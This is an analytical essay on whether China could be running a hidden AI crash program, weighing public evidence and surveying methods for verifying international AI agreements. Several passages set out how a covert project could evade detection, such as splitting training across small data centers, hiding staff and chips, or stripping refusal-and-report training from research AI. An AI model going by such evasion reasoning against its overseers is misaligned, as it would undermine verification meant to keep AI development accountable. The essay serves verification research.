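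The release also shows that a company can withhold a model with stronger hacking skills. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data to limit misuse. On the company's own test of exploiting real software flaws, the released model solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 33.3% for Kimi K3. A version trained with that material left in solved 90.5%, so a better hacking model existed inside Moonshot, at least as an experiment. Moonshot published that figure itself, and there is no public evidence that a government body requested or received the stronger version. But an agency that wanted it might only have to ask, which is one reason parallel work is much harder to rule out than a crash program.

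### Why Alibaba closed its flagship

Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max on November 16 without releasing its weights (Stan 2026, *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*). An observer who feared a crash program might see this as the start of a wider withdrawal from open releases.

Anyone can still pay to use Qwen4-Max, at $1.50 per million input tokens. Alibaba disclosed its size, 2.4 trillion parameters, and a set of test results, some of them unfavorable. A Korean summary of the launch, *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* (2026), lists 16 tests, and Qwen4-Max led in four. According to the same summary, Qwen3.8-Max, released in August, was the first model in Alibaba's Max line with public weights, so the company returned to its earlier practice of withholding them after one exception. Alibaba also plans to release the weights of smaller Qwen4 models.

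Companies have a commercial reason to close their best models, since they can't easily charge for a model they give away. *China's Mythos Moment*, a July 2026 article in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, observed that Chinese developers had already begun to close their models to make money.

New export rules may have provided another reason for secrecy. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026), a Reuters story from July, described meetings where the commerce ministry and companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai discussed limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models, including unreleased ones. One source said officials had also talked about making leaks of AI technology an offense under national security law.

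The draft rules the government published on October 16 were gentler on foreign customers. They would control exports of 23 AI technologies and cover models deployed abroad. But according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), they exclude access through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software use a model without having a copy of it. Alibaba sells Qwen4-Max this way. *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) attributes the same distinction to a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster.

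A government would draw this line if it wanted its companies to earn money abroad without revealing how their products work. It does little to help a hidden project, because the project's managers could keep its models at home without any export rule.

The rules have not ended open releases either. EconoTimes' *China Proposes Export Controls on 23 AI Technologies in Wider Draft* (2026) reports that a separate registration rule took effect on October 16. By October 22, DeepSeek and another Chinese developer, MiniMax, had registered to release models openly and license them abroad. Moonshot published its weights about two weeks later.

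Stricter rules may follow. In May 2026, legal experts at a discussion summarized by an official journal of China's Supreme People's Court proposed keeping the most sensitive models from public release or restricting them to domestic use. If China adopted that proposal, a leading model could disappear because a regulator considered it dangerous, so missing models would be almost as ambiguous a sign of a hidden program as missing travelers.

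### Papers and missing people

Chinese researchers publish a good deal about artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually defined as AI able to do any intellectual task a person can. *China's Cognitive AI Research*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, used published papers to show that China was actively pursuing general AI. The work involved a broad range of researchers, with the greatest concentration around Beijing. CSET's *Wuhan's AI Development* describes leading state-funded institutes trying another route to AGI, in which AI learns by interacting with real surroundings. In January 2025, even the army's newspaper printed an article on the subject, Rong and Hu's *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI*.

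How much the central government directs this research is less clear. Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* calls AGI a top-priority project in the Communist Party's technology planning. Strider and SCSP's *China’s AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025), by an American intelligence company and a nonprofit that promotes American competitiveness, found that the central government had not released an overall AGI policy. Both may be right, since the Party can set a priority without publishing a plan. Much of the evidence for state support is public, and open support is not evidence of a hidden program. For example, the city government and the science ministry back the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence.

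These studies show that many researchers still publish, but not whether the most important ones have stopped. To find out, someone would have to list the leading Chinese authors in 2023 on a subject such as training methods for large models, then check how many were still publishing or holding a visible job in 2026. The same count for a neighboring subject and for American authors would show how many names normally disappear. No good study of this kind has turned up, although one may exist. There is therefore little evidence for claims that China's best AI researchers have vanished, or that they plainly haven't.

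Such a count would have to allow for other reasons that authors disappear. A March 2026 reading list from the Hoover Institution includes a South China Morning Post report that China had urged a boycott of a top American AI conference over a ban related to sanctions. If Chinese authors complied, a survey based on that conference would show them disappearing because of a publicly reported boycott. Job changes would also create gaps. ChinaTalk remarks, presumably exaggerating, that everyone good on Alibaba's Qwen team had quit.

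### What the armed forces buy

Procurement provides the best public evidence of parallel work. Strider and SCSP identified 856 organizations involved in building China's AI data centers and found that at least 88 had documented ties to the military, the defense industry or US-sanctioned organizations. C4ADS (2026), an American research group, found that a subsidiary of the state company China Telecom runs at least four data centers in Xinjiang and serves bodies designated as military or intelligence agencies. The Hoover list also includes a Reuters report that Chinese universities with military links had bought servers containing restricted AI chips.

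A "tie" can be loose, since a company that sells cooling equipment to the navy may also sell it to a commercial data center. Strider and SCSP also both have some interest in making the threat look serious. Still, it would be surprising if a large military bought no AI, and the draft export rules suggest that officials expect it to buy some. According to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), the rules would ban exports of the core technology of models trained on the state's key sensitive data, and of AI agents that serve national defense or core government work.

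None of these purchases looks large enough for a crash program, but such a program could be hard to detect. Strider and SCSP counted 207 AI data centers, of which 101 had only been announced. Their planned and working capacity was more than 750 exaflops (an exaflop is a billion billion calculations per second), while the official goal for 2025 was 105. During a building boom that size, a secret project could take over a commercial site instead of placing its own suspicious order. ChinaTalk notes that nobody has a reliable estimate of China's AI computing power.

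### The complex southwest of Beijing

Joe Webster, a senior fellow at the American think tank the Atlantic Council, suggests in *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program* that a program could be hidden in a guarded military complex. The complex covers about 1,500 acres, roughly ten times the size of the Pentagon, and has signs of underground construction. Webster argues that it has room for an enormous data center and that its official purpose would explain the guards. A nearby lake could supply cooling water and partly mask the heat. He also thinks one huge site would suit a program better than several distant ones, because chips that train a model together lose time exchanging data over long distances.

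Webster writes that "there is no public evidence of large-scale AI computing facilities" at the complex, based on what he calls a preliminary, non-specialist review. He argues only that the site would be suitable for a data center.

Grey Dynamics' *China’s Military Ambition Seen in World’s Largest Command Center* says military experts expect the complex to replace the army's existing command center in the Western Hills. A wartime command center would be large, closely guarded and partly underground whether or not it also contained AI chips, so these features have a likelihood ratio close to 1.

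Webster adds that the Communist Party would try to conceal a covert program. That is a fair reason not to be reassured by the lack of evidence, especially after one amateur review, but it is no reason to be more suspicious. Many officials treated the lack of evidence as grounds for more suspicion of Iraq, but Webster doesn't make that argument about China.

### ChinaTalk's three scenarios

ChinaTalk published three fictional stories about what Beijing would do if a Chinese company built a model as good at hacking as Anthropic's Claude Mythos. The model in the stories is an invented one, GLM 6 from Z.ai.

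In the first story, "let it rip", Z.ai publishes the weights within hours of announcing the model. Security specialists then discover what it can do, but by then nobody can withdraw it. Beijing accepts the damage but checks later models more strictly.

The second is a Chinese version of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted release. Ministries and important state companies get the model first and use it to fix their own systems, while the Ministry of State Security looks for flaws to exploit abroad. Officials keep extending the evaluation because nobody wants to be blamed for approving a release. Eventually Z.ai publishes a weakened version and sells access to a better one.

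In the last story, the "black box", outsiders hear only rumors. New rules give the government exclusive early access to every important model. When GLM 6 proves exceptional, the security services keep the full version and let Z.ai release one with weaker hacking abilities. Other companies sign over some of their computing power to Z.ai. Reuters learns of a meeting, but nobody can prove that the model is exceptional until foreign governments and companies start reporting more attacks. Z.ai continues to publish research and sell consumer products, while vetted staff in a sealed-off government division surrender their passports.

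Four of the writers, who sign with their first names, estimated how likely each outcome was.

| Writer | Let it rip | Restricted release | Black box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jordan | 20% | 65% | 15% |
| Aqib | 45% | 45% | 10% |
| Lily | 35% | 45% | 20% |
| Irene | 30% | 25% | 45% |
| Average | 32.5% | 45% | 22.5% |

Jordan doubts that Xi Jinping would nationalize the industry, because Xi learned from an earlier crackdown on technology companies that the state can't be relied on for breakthroughs. But he expects openness to end, because it benefits many in China a little while creating problems for a powerful security service. Aqib was impressed that Moonshot had released Kimi K3 without any visible interference.

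Irene is the outlier, and her reasons bear most directly on hidden programs. China built its first nuclear weapons and satellite in secret, and under Mao it moved defense industries to hidden cities in the remote west. She argues that a model is easier to hide than a factory, particularly when so many companies are training their own. The researchers would be harder to hide, because China has few star AI researchers, they know one another, and many have worked abroad. She therefore imagined the state absorbing part of an existing company rather than setting up a new secret laboratory, which would have to recruit from the same small circle.

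The black box begins as parallel work and could grow into something closer to a crash program. Most of the tests in the earlier table would fail to detect it, because papers and products would keep appearing. But other companies would visibly lose computing power, which should slow their progress. Moonshot's October results show no sign of a slowdown.

Events since July have not settled the forecasts. Moonshot says its new model is still behind the best closed models at hacking, so the moment the forecasts were about may not have arrived. The weakened public release resembles part of both the restricted and black-box scenarios, but the state has no known role in it.

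### The secret chipmaking machine

China has recently run at least one project that fits the definition of a hidden crash program, though it builds chipmaking machines rather than AI. The most advanced chips require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which uses light to etch very fine circuits onto silicon. Only the Dutch company ASML sells EUV machines, and it has never sold one to a customer in China. Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (December 2025) reported that a team in a guarded laboratory in Shenzhen had completed a prototype EUV machine early that year.

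The Shenzhen machine produced EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. The government wanted chips from it by 2028, while people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic. The state ran the project, and Huawei coordinated a network of companies and institutes with thousands of engineers. China had publicly announced its goal of chip independence, which it had pursued for six years, but kept the Shenzhen project secret.

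| Part of the project | How it was hidden | What outsiders could see |
|---|---|---|
| Former ASML engineers | Identity cards in false names, and aliases at work | Recruiters for Huawei had approached ASML staff since at least 2020 |
| Huawei's chip teams | Isolation from one another, limits on phones, weeknights spent on-site | Little |
| Research institutes | Classification under national security | Eight patents on EUV light sources in 18 months, and an online advertisement for lithography researchers |
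| Parts | Intermediary companies that sometimes masked the buyer | Auctions of older ASML equipment |
| Money | No public budget for the laboratory | Policy documents offering chip experts bonuses of about $420,000 to $700,000 |

Outsiders noticed some of this. In April 2025 Dutch intelligence warned that China was recruiting Western scientists and employees of high-tech companies. But the same month, after the prototype was finished, ASML's chief executive said China would need "many, many years" to develop the technology. He may still be right about commercial production. Reuters learned that the machine existed from two people who knew the project, not from these traces, and used patents, job advertisements and auction listings to add detail.

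Semafor's *China advances on its AI 'Manhattan Project'* (2025) quoted a China watcher who suspected a "massive security failure" by the Dutch authorities. But Reuters reported that European privacy laws limit ASML's ability to track former employees, so some clues may have been unavailable. Semafor's headline also shows how a false alarm can start, since someone who read only the headline could easily think Reuters had found a secret project to build superintelligence. The machine would make chips for phones and weapons as well as AI.

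The case should somewhat raise an observer's prior that a hidden program exists, because it shows that the Chinese state will start such a project and can keep it hidden for a time. It should also make the observer trust publication blackouts less as a sign of one. A former ASML head of light source technology led the Shanghai team that filed the eight patents, so anyone waiting for the experts to stop publishing would have seen new filings instead. Many of the other recruits had recently retired from corporate jobs, and few outsiders would have expected papers from them.

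The invented example earlier assumed that a hidden program had a 60% chance of causing a publication blackout, so continued publication lowered the estimated probability of a program from 5% to about 2%. If programs like the one in Shenzhen cause a blackout only 20% of the time, continued publication lowers the estimate from 5% to only about 4%.

An AI program would be harder to staff with retired experts. Retired engineers with detailed knowledge of an existing machine could copy much of it, but no comparable group of retirees knows the newest AI models. As Irene pointed out, the people who know most about these models are in the middle of public careers.

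### How far the evidence goes

To compare the three explanations, an observer can give each a starting probability, multiply it by the chance of each observation if that explanation is true, and rescale the results to add up to 100%. The crash program has two rows because its two forms would produce very different observations. All the inputs are invented, and the method treats the observations as independent.

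| Explanation | Starting probability | Chance of the travel limits | Chance of a near-frontier open release | Chance of the military ties found | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash program that absorbs the companies | 5% | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.9 | about 1% |
| Crash program that leaves them alone | 5% | 0.7 | 0.55 | 0.9 | about 7% |
| Industry protection | 50% | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.4 | about 33% |
| Parallel work | 40% | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.9 | about 59% |

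On these numbers, parallel work is the most likely explanation, mainly because of the procurement evidence. That ranking could easily change, because Chinese technology companies and the state overlap so much that ties to the military might turn up even without any important secret AI work. An observer who raised the 0.4 figure to 0.9 for that reason would put industry protection at 53%, parallel work at 42% and the two kinds of crash program at 5% together.

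The low estimate for a crash program that has absorbed the leading companies is much better supported. Moonshot's release alone makes such a program hard to believe, and Alibaba's decision to close one model is weak evidence for it because the company still sells that model to anyone. The desire to protect industry also explains the travel limits and export rules well enough, even if some secret government work is going on as well.

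The public evidence barely changes the probability of a separate crash program, which is low mostly because the starting assumption was 5%. Someone who started at 20% would still find such a program fairly likely after seeing all the evidence above. The program would have to draw its researchers from elsewhere, so a careful count of missing researchers would test for it better than the release of another downloadable model would.

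## 2024–2026: research on other ways to detect a secret AI project

A count of missing researchers would cover only one need of a separate Chinese crash program, which would also require chips, buildings, electricity, cooling and money. Since 2024, several groups have studied whether these needs would reveal a secret project, mostly to learn whether states could check compliance with a future agreement to limit AI. No such agreement was in force in late 2026, so an observer today can use only some of the methods they describe.

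*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) gives an early list of ten methods, sorted by how much cooperation a watching state would need. Five are *national technical means*, a state's own tools for monitoring others: images from satellites and aircraft, whistleblowers, and data on energy use, customs and finance. Three are inspections of data centers, chip factories and AI developers, which require the host country's permission. The other two would require manufacturers to build chips that report their own location or use.

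| What a project needs | Trace it may leave | Ordinary explanation for the trace |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Customs records, sellers' customer lists | Commercial computing |
| Buildings | Construction that satellites can photograph | Other data centers or factories |
| Electricity | New power lines, heavy use of the local grid | Any energy-hungry industry |
| Cooling | Cooling units, heat in infrared images | Any large data center |
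| Money | Large purchases of specialized equipment | Commercial investment |
| Skilled people | Hiring, absences, leaks | Ordinary job changes |

### The power that 100,000 chips need

Electricity use is the easiest trace to quantify. Researchers often measure computing power in units of Nvidia's H100, an AI chip released in 2022. Nvidia rates a server with eight H100s at up to 10.2 kilowatts. A project with 100,000 of the chips would need 12,500 of these servers, which could draw about 130 megawatts, not counting the power to cool the building. That is more power than 100,000 American homes use.

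A load of that size is hard to miss and gives analysts a place to investigate, but it is little evidence of what the site is for. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, cites a 2023 estimate that about 500 data centers worldwide had a capacity above 10 megawatts. Fewer would have had 130 megawatts, but companies have built many large sites since. The paper also cites an estimate that more than 80% of data centers' electricity went to work other than AI.

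The power needed to train a model of a given ability also falls over time, which makes a secret project harder to detect. According to the estimates that Scher and Thiergart use, better algorithms cut the computing needed by a factor of about three each year, and chips do about 1.6 times as much work per watt each year. At those rates, a model that takes 130 megawatts to train today would take about 5.5 megawatts in two years. A state trying to stay ahead of its rivals would benefit less, because the rivals would use the same improvements to train better models at their large sites.

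A project may not need one large site. Scher and Thiergart consider a training run spread over 20 data centers, each holding 5,000 chips and drawing about 6 megawatts. They think that such a small power draw would be of little use for detection, and that a state could afford the extra cost of splitting the work. They say searching for secret data centers may work if the relevant sites hold more than 50,000 chips. Hendrycks and colleagues' claim that large AI projects are easy to find is therefore most convincing for a state that builds a single enormous site.

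### Satellites and the chip trail

Commercial satellites can show details less than a meter across, which Wasil and colleagues think is enough to identify specialized cooling units. The International Atomic Energy Agency already uses such images to check what states tell it and to plan inspections. Scher and Thiergart rate satellite monitoring as highly feasible for states to set up within a year, but say the images probably can't distinguish AI data centers from others and may not always distinguish data centers from other industrial buildings.

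*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats satellite images and public information only as supplements to stronger methods. It says that even after an observer locates a data center, there is "a large leap" to finding out how its owner uses it. Webster's argument about the military complex near Beijing has the same gap between locating a site and knowing its use.

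Scher and Thiergart would rather track the chips. Fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced ones, and chips are more closely tied than buildings to the activity an agreement would restrict. States could record chips as they leave the factory, keep a registry of owners and locations, and count the chips at each site. They think states could have the registry and the site counts within a year. Chips that prove their own location would take two to four years, and would work only if nobody could extract the secret digital key that identifies each chip.

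American export controls have already tested chip tracking against determined buyers, with poor results. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought computing power equal to 660,000 H100s (range 290,000 to 1.6 million) into China through 2025, about a third of the country's total. Indictments and news investigations account for nearly 300,000, perhaps less than half of what was smuggled.

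Public records can sometimes show where such chips went. C4ADS (2026) used Chinese procurement records to identify 56 restricted Nvidia chips that universities and research institutes bought between July 2025 and January 2026. It also traced 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, through Vietnam, India and Malaysia. These amounts are tiny compared with Epoch AI's estimate.

The smuggled chips would be enough for six projects of 100,000 chips each, but they are weak evidence that any such project exists. Because of export controls, a Chinese company that wanted restricted chips for an ordinary chatbot also had to hide the purchase. The controls have also made it harder to estimate how many chips a real crash program could use.

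### Inspections and monitored chips

Inspectors could resolve much of this uncertainty by counting the chips at a site and examining records of their use. Scher and Thiergart think inspections could begin almost immediately if governments agreed to them. New START, a nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia, allowed each country 18 inspections a year, mainly to count weapons.

Baker and colleagues divide the task into four checks: that a state has accurately described its uses of AI chips, that those uses follow the rules, that its declared data centers run nothing else, and that it has no undeclared data centers. A cheating state would choose whichever check was easiest to defeat, so even excellent inspections of declared sites would do little good if nobody could find the hidden ones.

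They propose six "layers", each covering all four checks. Three are technical. Security features inside the chips could record what the chips do, devices on the network could copy some of the data passing between chips, and sensors could compare the chips' power use with the work the owner reports. None of these is ready for use against a capable state. Existing chips probably have flaws that their owners could exploit, and the external devices need more research and perhaps millions of installations.

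The other three layers are whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. They are ready sooner, but Baker and colleagues say it is unclear how effective they are.

| Method | Wasil and colleagues | Scher and Thiergart | Baker and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites | Useful for finding large sites | Highly feasible, but can't show what a site is for | A supplement only |
| Power use | May catch only large violations | Too small a trace at a 5,000-chip site | Too many other uses of power |
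| Chip tracking | Promising in the long term | The best basis for monitoring | Existing chips are a challenge |
| Inspections | Informative, but need permission | Feasible now, but politically difficult | Could miss well-hidden sites |
| Whistleblowers | May know what outsiders can't see | Likely to be effective | Ready, but effectiveness unclear |
| Interviews | Part of inspecting developers | Likely to be effective | Ready, but effectiveness unclear |
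| National intelligence | Requires no permission | One part of a wider search | May work without cooperation |

### People who might talk

The case for relying on people is that large groups find it hard to keep a secret. Baker and colleagues counted the contributors named in AI companies' papers on their models and found 287 for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3, and 1,254 for Google DeepMind's Gemini. These lists probably leave out many others who might notice a violation, such as the people who build and maintain data centers.

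If each of *n* people has an independent chance *q* of revealing a project, the chance that at least one does so is

$$1-(1-q)^n$$

If each person had a 0.5% chance of leaking (an invented value for *q*), a project with 50 staff would leak 22% of the time, one with 287 about 76% of the time, and one with 1,254 almost always. This calculation assumes that each person's chance is independent, but in a real project the chances would be linked, because a government would choose people it trusted and watch them, which would lower everyone's chance of talking.

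A leak must also reach someone who will use it. The Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union but apparently not to German intelligence.

Wasil and colleagues cite an American program that pays people who report financial fraud. Three whistleblowers shared $83 million after revealing that the bank Merrill Lynch had misused customers' money. The precedent shows that rewards can work, but a bank employee in New York risks much less than an engineer in a secret state laboratory. Pasechnik, a closer comparison, revealed the Soviet biological weapons program only after defecting on a trip to Paris.

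Travel limits would make a defection like his harder, especially if they also cover families. China's limits may exist only to protect its industry, but they reduce the chance that outsiders will hear from someone who knows about a secret program. The absence of defectors from a country with such limits is therefore weaker evidence that it has no secret program.

Interviews have a similar weakness, because the host government controls the setting. Iraqi security officers watched scientists during UN interviews before the 2003 war. Baker and colleagues think people who are lying together may contradict one another, but doubt that anyone can rely on this.

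National intelligence, which includes spies, hacking and intercepted messages, can work without the help of the state being watched. The International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies rather than its own work. But other countries can't easily check what an intelligence agency tells them. Colin Powell's 2003 presentation to the UN Security Council relied on real intercepts and led to a false conclusion.

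### When the secret project is research

Most of these methods are suited to detecting a project that trains a large model. Scher's *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* covers a harder case, a project that looks for better ways to train models. It starts from a draft treaty he wrote with colleagues at MIRI, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), under which the United States and China lead a halt to advanced AI development. The treaty bans very large training runs and requires owners to keep any group of more than 16 H100 chips, or the equivalent, in a monitored facility. It also bans some research, because better algorithms would eventually let people build dangerous systems with the computing power still available to them.

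Such research can require very little hardware. Scher cites a study by his colleague Peter Barnett of the algorithmic advances behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers developed around half of those advances with less computing power than eight H100s provide. One server could do that work, using about as much power as nine American homes. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size.

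But small experiments may not be enough. Many ideas that succeed on a small scale fail on a large one, and some of the most important advances work much better in large models than in small ones. To learn whether an idea will improve a leading model, researchers therefore have to test it with far more chips, which makes them easier to detect. Experts disagree about how much research depends on such tests.

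The more hardware a hidden program would use, the more a failed search counts as evidence against it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a publication blackout has raised the probability of a hidden program to 51%, as in the earlier example, and analysts then search for an unexplained data center. They would find one 60% of the time if the program had a large site, and 5% of the time by mistake if there were no program. Finding a site would raise the probability to about 93%, and finding none would lower it to about 31%. If the program used only a few servers, the search would have the same 5% chance of turning up a suspicious site whether or not the program existed, so neither result would change the 51%.

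Scher lists 28 ways to monitor research or prevent violations. Eight concern covert projects, 12 organizations that have declared themselves to inspectors, and five the use of monitored chips, while three aim to stop dangerous models and methods from spreading. He informally ranks the methods within each group and puts whistleblowers first among those for covert projects. He suggests secure ways to report a project, rewards modeled on the American fraud program, and asylum for whistleblowers and their families.

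The next method is intelligence gathering, starting with people and organizations already known to be capable of the work. Agencies could intercept their communications, look for payments that suggest hiring or chip rentals, and talk to researchers and people close to them. To find unknown projects, agencies could also read public research, since a few violators might publish for ideological reasons. Scher expects reading public research to work mainly against people who aren't trying to hide.

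Scher's other proposals for detecting covert projects include interviews, international search warrants and fake job offers that test whether researchers would join an illegal project. The treaty banning chemical weapons already lets its members demand short-notice inspections of any site, but no country has ever done so. Scher also mentions lie detectors. He acknowledges that scientists have not shown them to be reliable, but suggests that even a weak result might be a reason to investigate further.

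For declared organizations, he proposes auditors who work inside the company, software that checks code for banned research, and tests for unexplained improvements in models. Like the air sampling that detected the first Soviet bomb, those tests look for the result of a program. But inspectors would need access to the model, so the tests can't detect a project that keeps its models entirely secret.

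Some of Scher's proposals for a halt would make secrecy weaker evidence of a hidden project. Inspectors would review papers before publication, and some researchers would have to work in secured rooms without their phones. Scher guesses that total effort on frontier research would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. Many leading authors would stop publishing to comply with the law, so a publication blackout would be about as likely without a secret project as with one (a likelihood ratio close to 1). An observer would learn more by checking where the authors had gone.

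Scher warns that the same tools could help a government suppress dissent or legitimate research. He is uncertain how easily countries could verify a research ban. He considers secret data centers the hardest problem and thinks whistleblowers and intelligence agencies are probably the best means of finding covert projects.

### The AI 2040 estimates

The most specific figures on covert projects come from a 2026 scenario called *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. AI Futures Project, which wrote it, calls the plan a recommendation, not a prediction. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the group estimates that the two governments could track down 98.5% of existing AI chips, most of them in giant data centers and the rest through sellers' records. Rodriguez and Cox write in their summary of the plan that about 99%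 of AI computing power is in large data centers that owners could declare.

Those figures assume that both governments cooperate and that chip companies open their records. The smuggling into China happened without such cooperation, so the 98.5% does not measure what American intelligence could find today.

The remaining chips could still support a substantial project. A reader commenting on *Plan A*, an AI Futures Project post on further research, quotes the group's estimate that if China began a year before the deal, it could divert 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI computing power (80% interval) without the United States getting "unambiguous evidence of violation". The reader puts the middle estimate at 1.5 million H100 equivalents, or 15 times the 100,000-chip example. American analysts might have weaker evidence of the diversion, but they would then face the familiar problem of interpreting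 it.

AI Futures Project expects a chip shortage to slow such a project greatly. Its best guess is that a tenfold cut in computing power makes rapid, AI-driven progress six times slower, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8. If the same ratio held for a second tenfold cut, a project with a hundredth of a rival's computing power would be about 36 times slower. Rodriguez and Cox therefore say that a covert project using smuggled chips couldn't keep up with open ones.

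That conclusion depends on the open projects continuing to advance. Under the halt Scher has in mind, they would stop advancing, and even a slow covert project could eventually pass them. The covert project might also benefit from other people's discoveries, since methods spread more easily than chips. The group says its members had different intuitions about covert projects and that it remains substantially uncertain.

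### If AI does the research

Detecting a secret project by monitoring people depends on the project needing many of them. Scher expects AI to do a large share, perhaps all, of AI research by the time any halt takes effect. A secret project now needs experts and computing power, but after full automation it would need only computing power. AI systems are also easy to copy and much harder to detect than human researchers, especially if they can run on ordinary computers.

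Baker and colleagues warned in 2025 that automation could make whistleblowers and interviews less effective. In June 2026, Scher wrote that the leading companies were trying to automate their engineers' and researchers' work, but that people were still important to it. He expected the balance to shift substantially toward automation within several years.

Even if AI agents could complete half of the tasks that researchers gave them, a secret project could not cut its research staff by half. Researchers would probably give the agents the tasks that agents do best, and people would still have to choose the research question, divide it into tasks, and notice wrong answers. A laboratory may also use the time saved to run more experiments with the same staff.

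A rough calculation with invented numbers shows how partial automation might affect the risk of a leak. Suppose that tasks suitable for agents take up half of all research time, that agents complete half of them, and that checking the results takes no time. The work would then need 25% fewer people, so a project with 287 staff could manage with about 215. If each person has a 0.5% chance of talking, as assumed earlier, the probability of a leak would fall only from 76% to 66%. If later systems reduced the staff to 50, the probability would fall to 22%.

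Automation also means that a project leaves less evidence from people and more from computing. A secret project would need chips and power to run its AI researchers as well as its experiments. But Scher notes that running a model takes relatively few chips, so this trace could be small.

Some people would remain even in a fully automated project. Baker and colleagues mention its leaders, the staff who build and maintain data centers, and anyone who oversees the AI. They also suggest that governments could require developers to train AI systems that do research to refuse banned work and report it. A state running a secret project could remove that training, but the people who removed it could become whistleblowers.

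Automation has a more serious effect on the evidence from missing researchers, because a project that needs few famous scientists can leave the rest in their usual jobs. In the earlier example based on Peierls's lecture lists, finding scientists still in their university posts lowered the probability of a crash program from 50% to about 9%. If automation made that finding five times as likely under such a program, it would lower the probability only to 33%.
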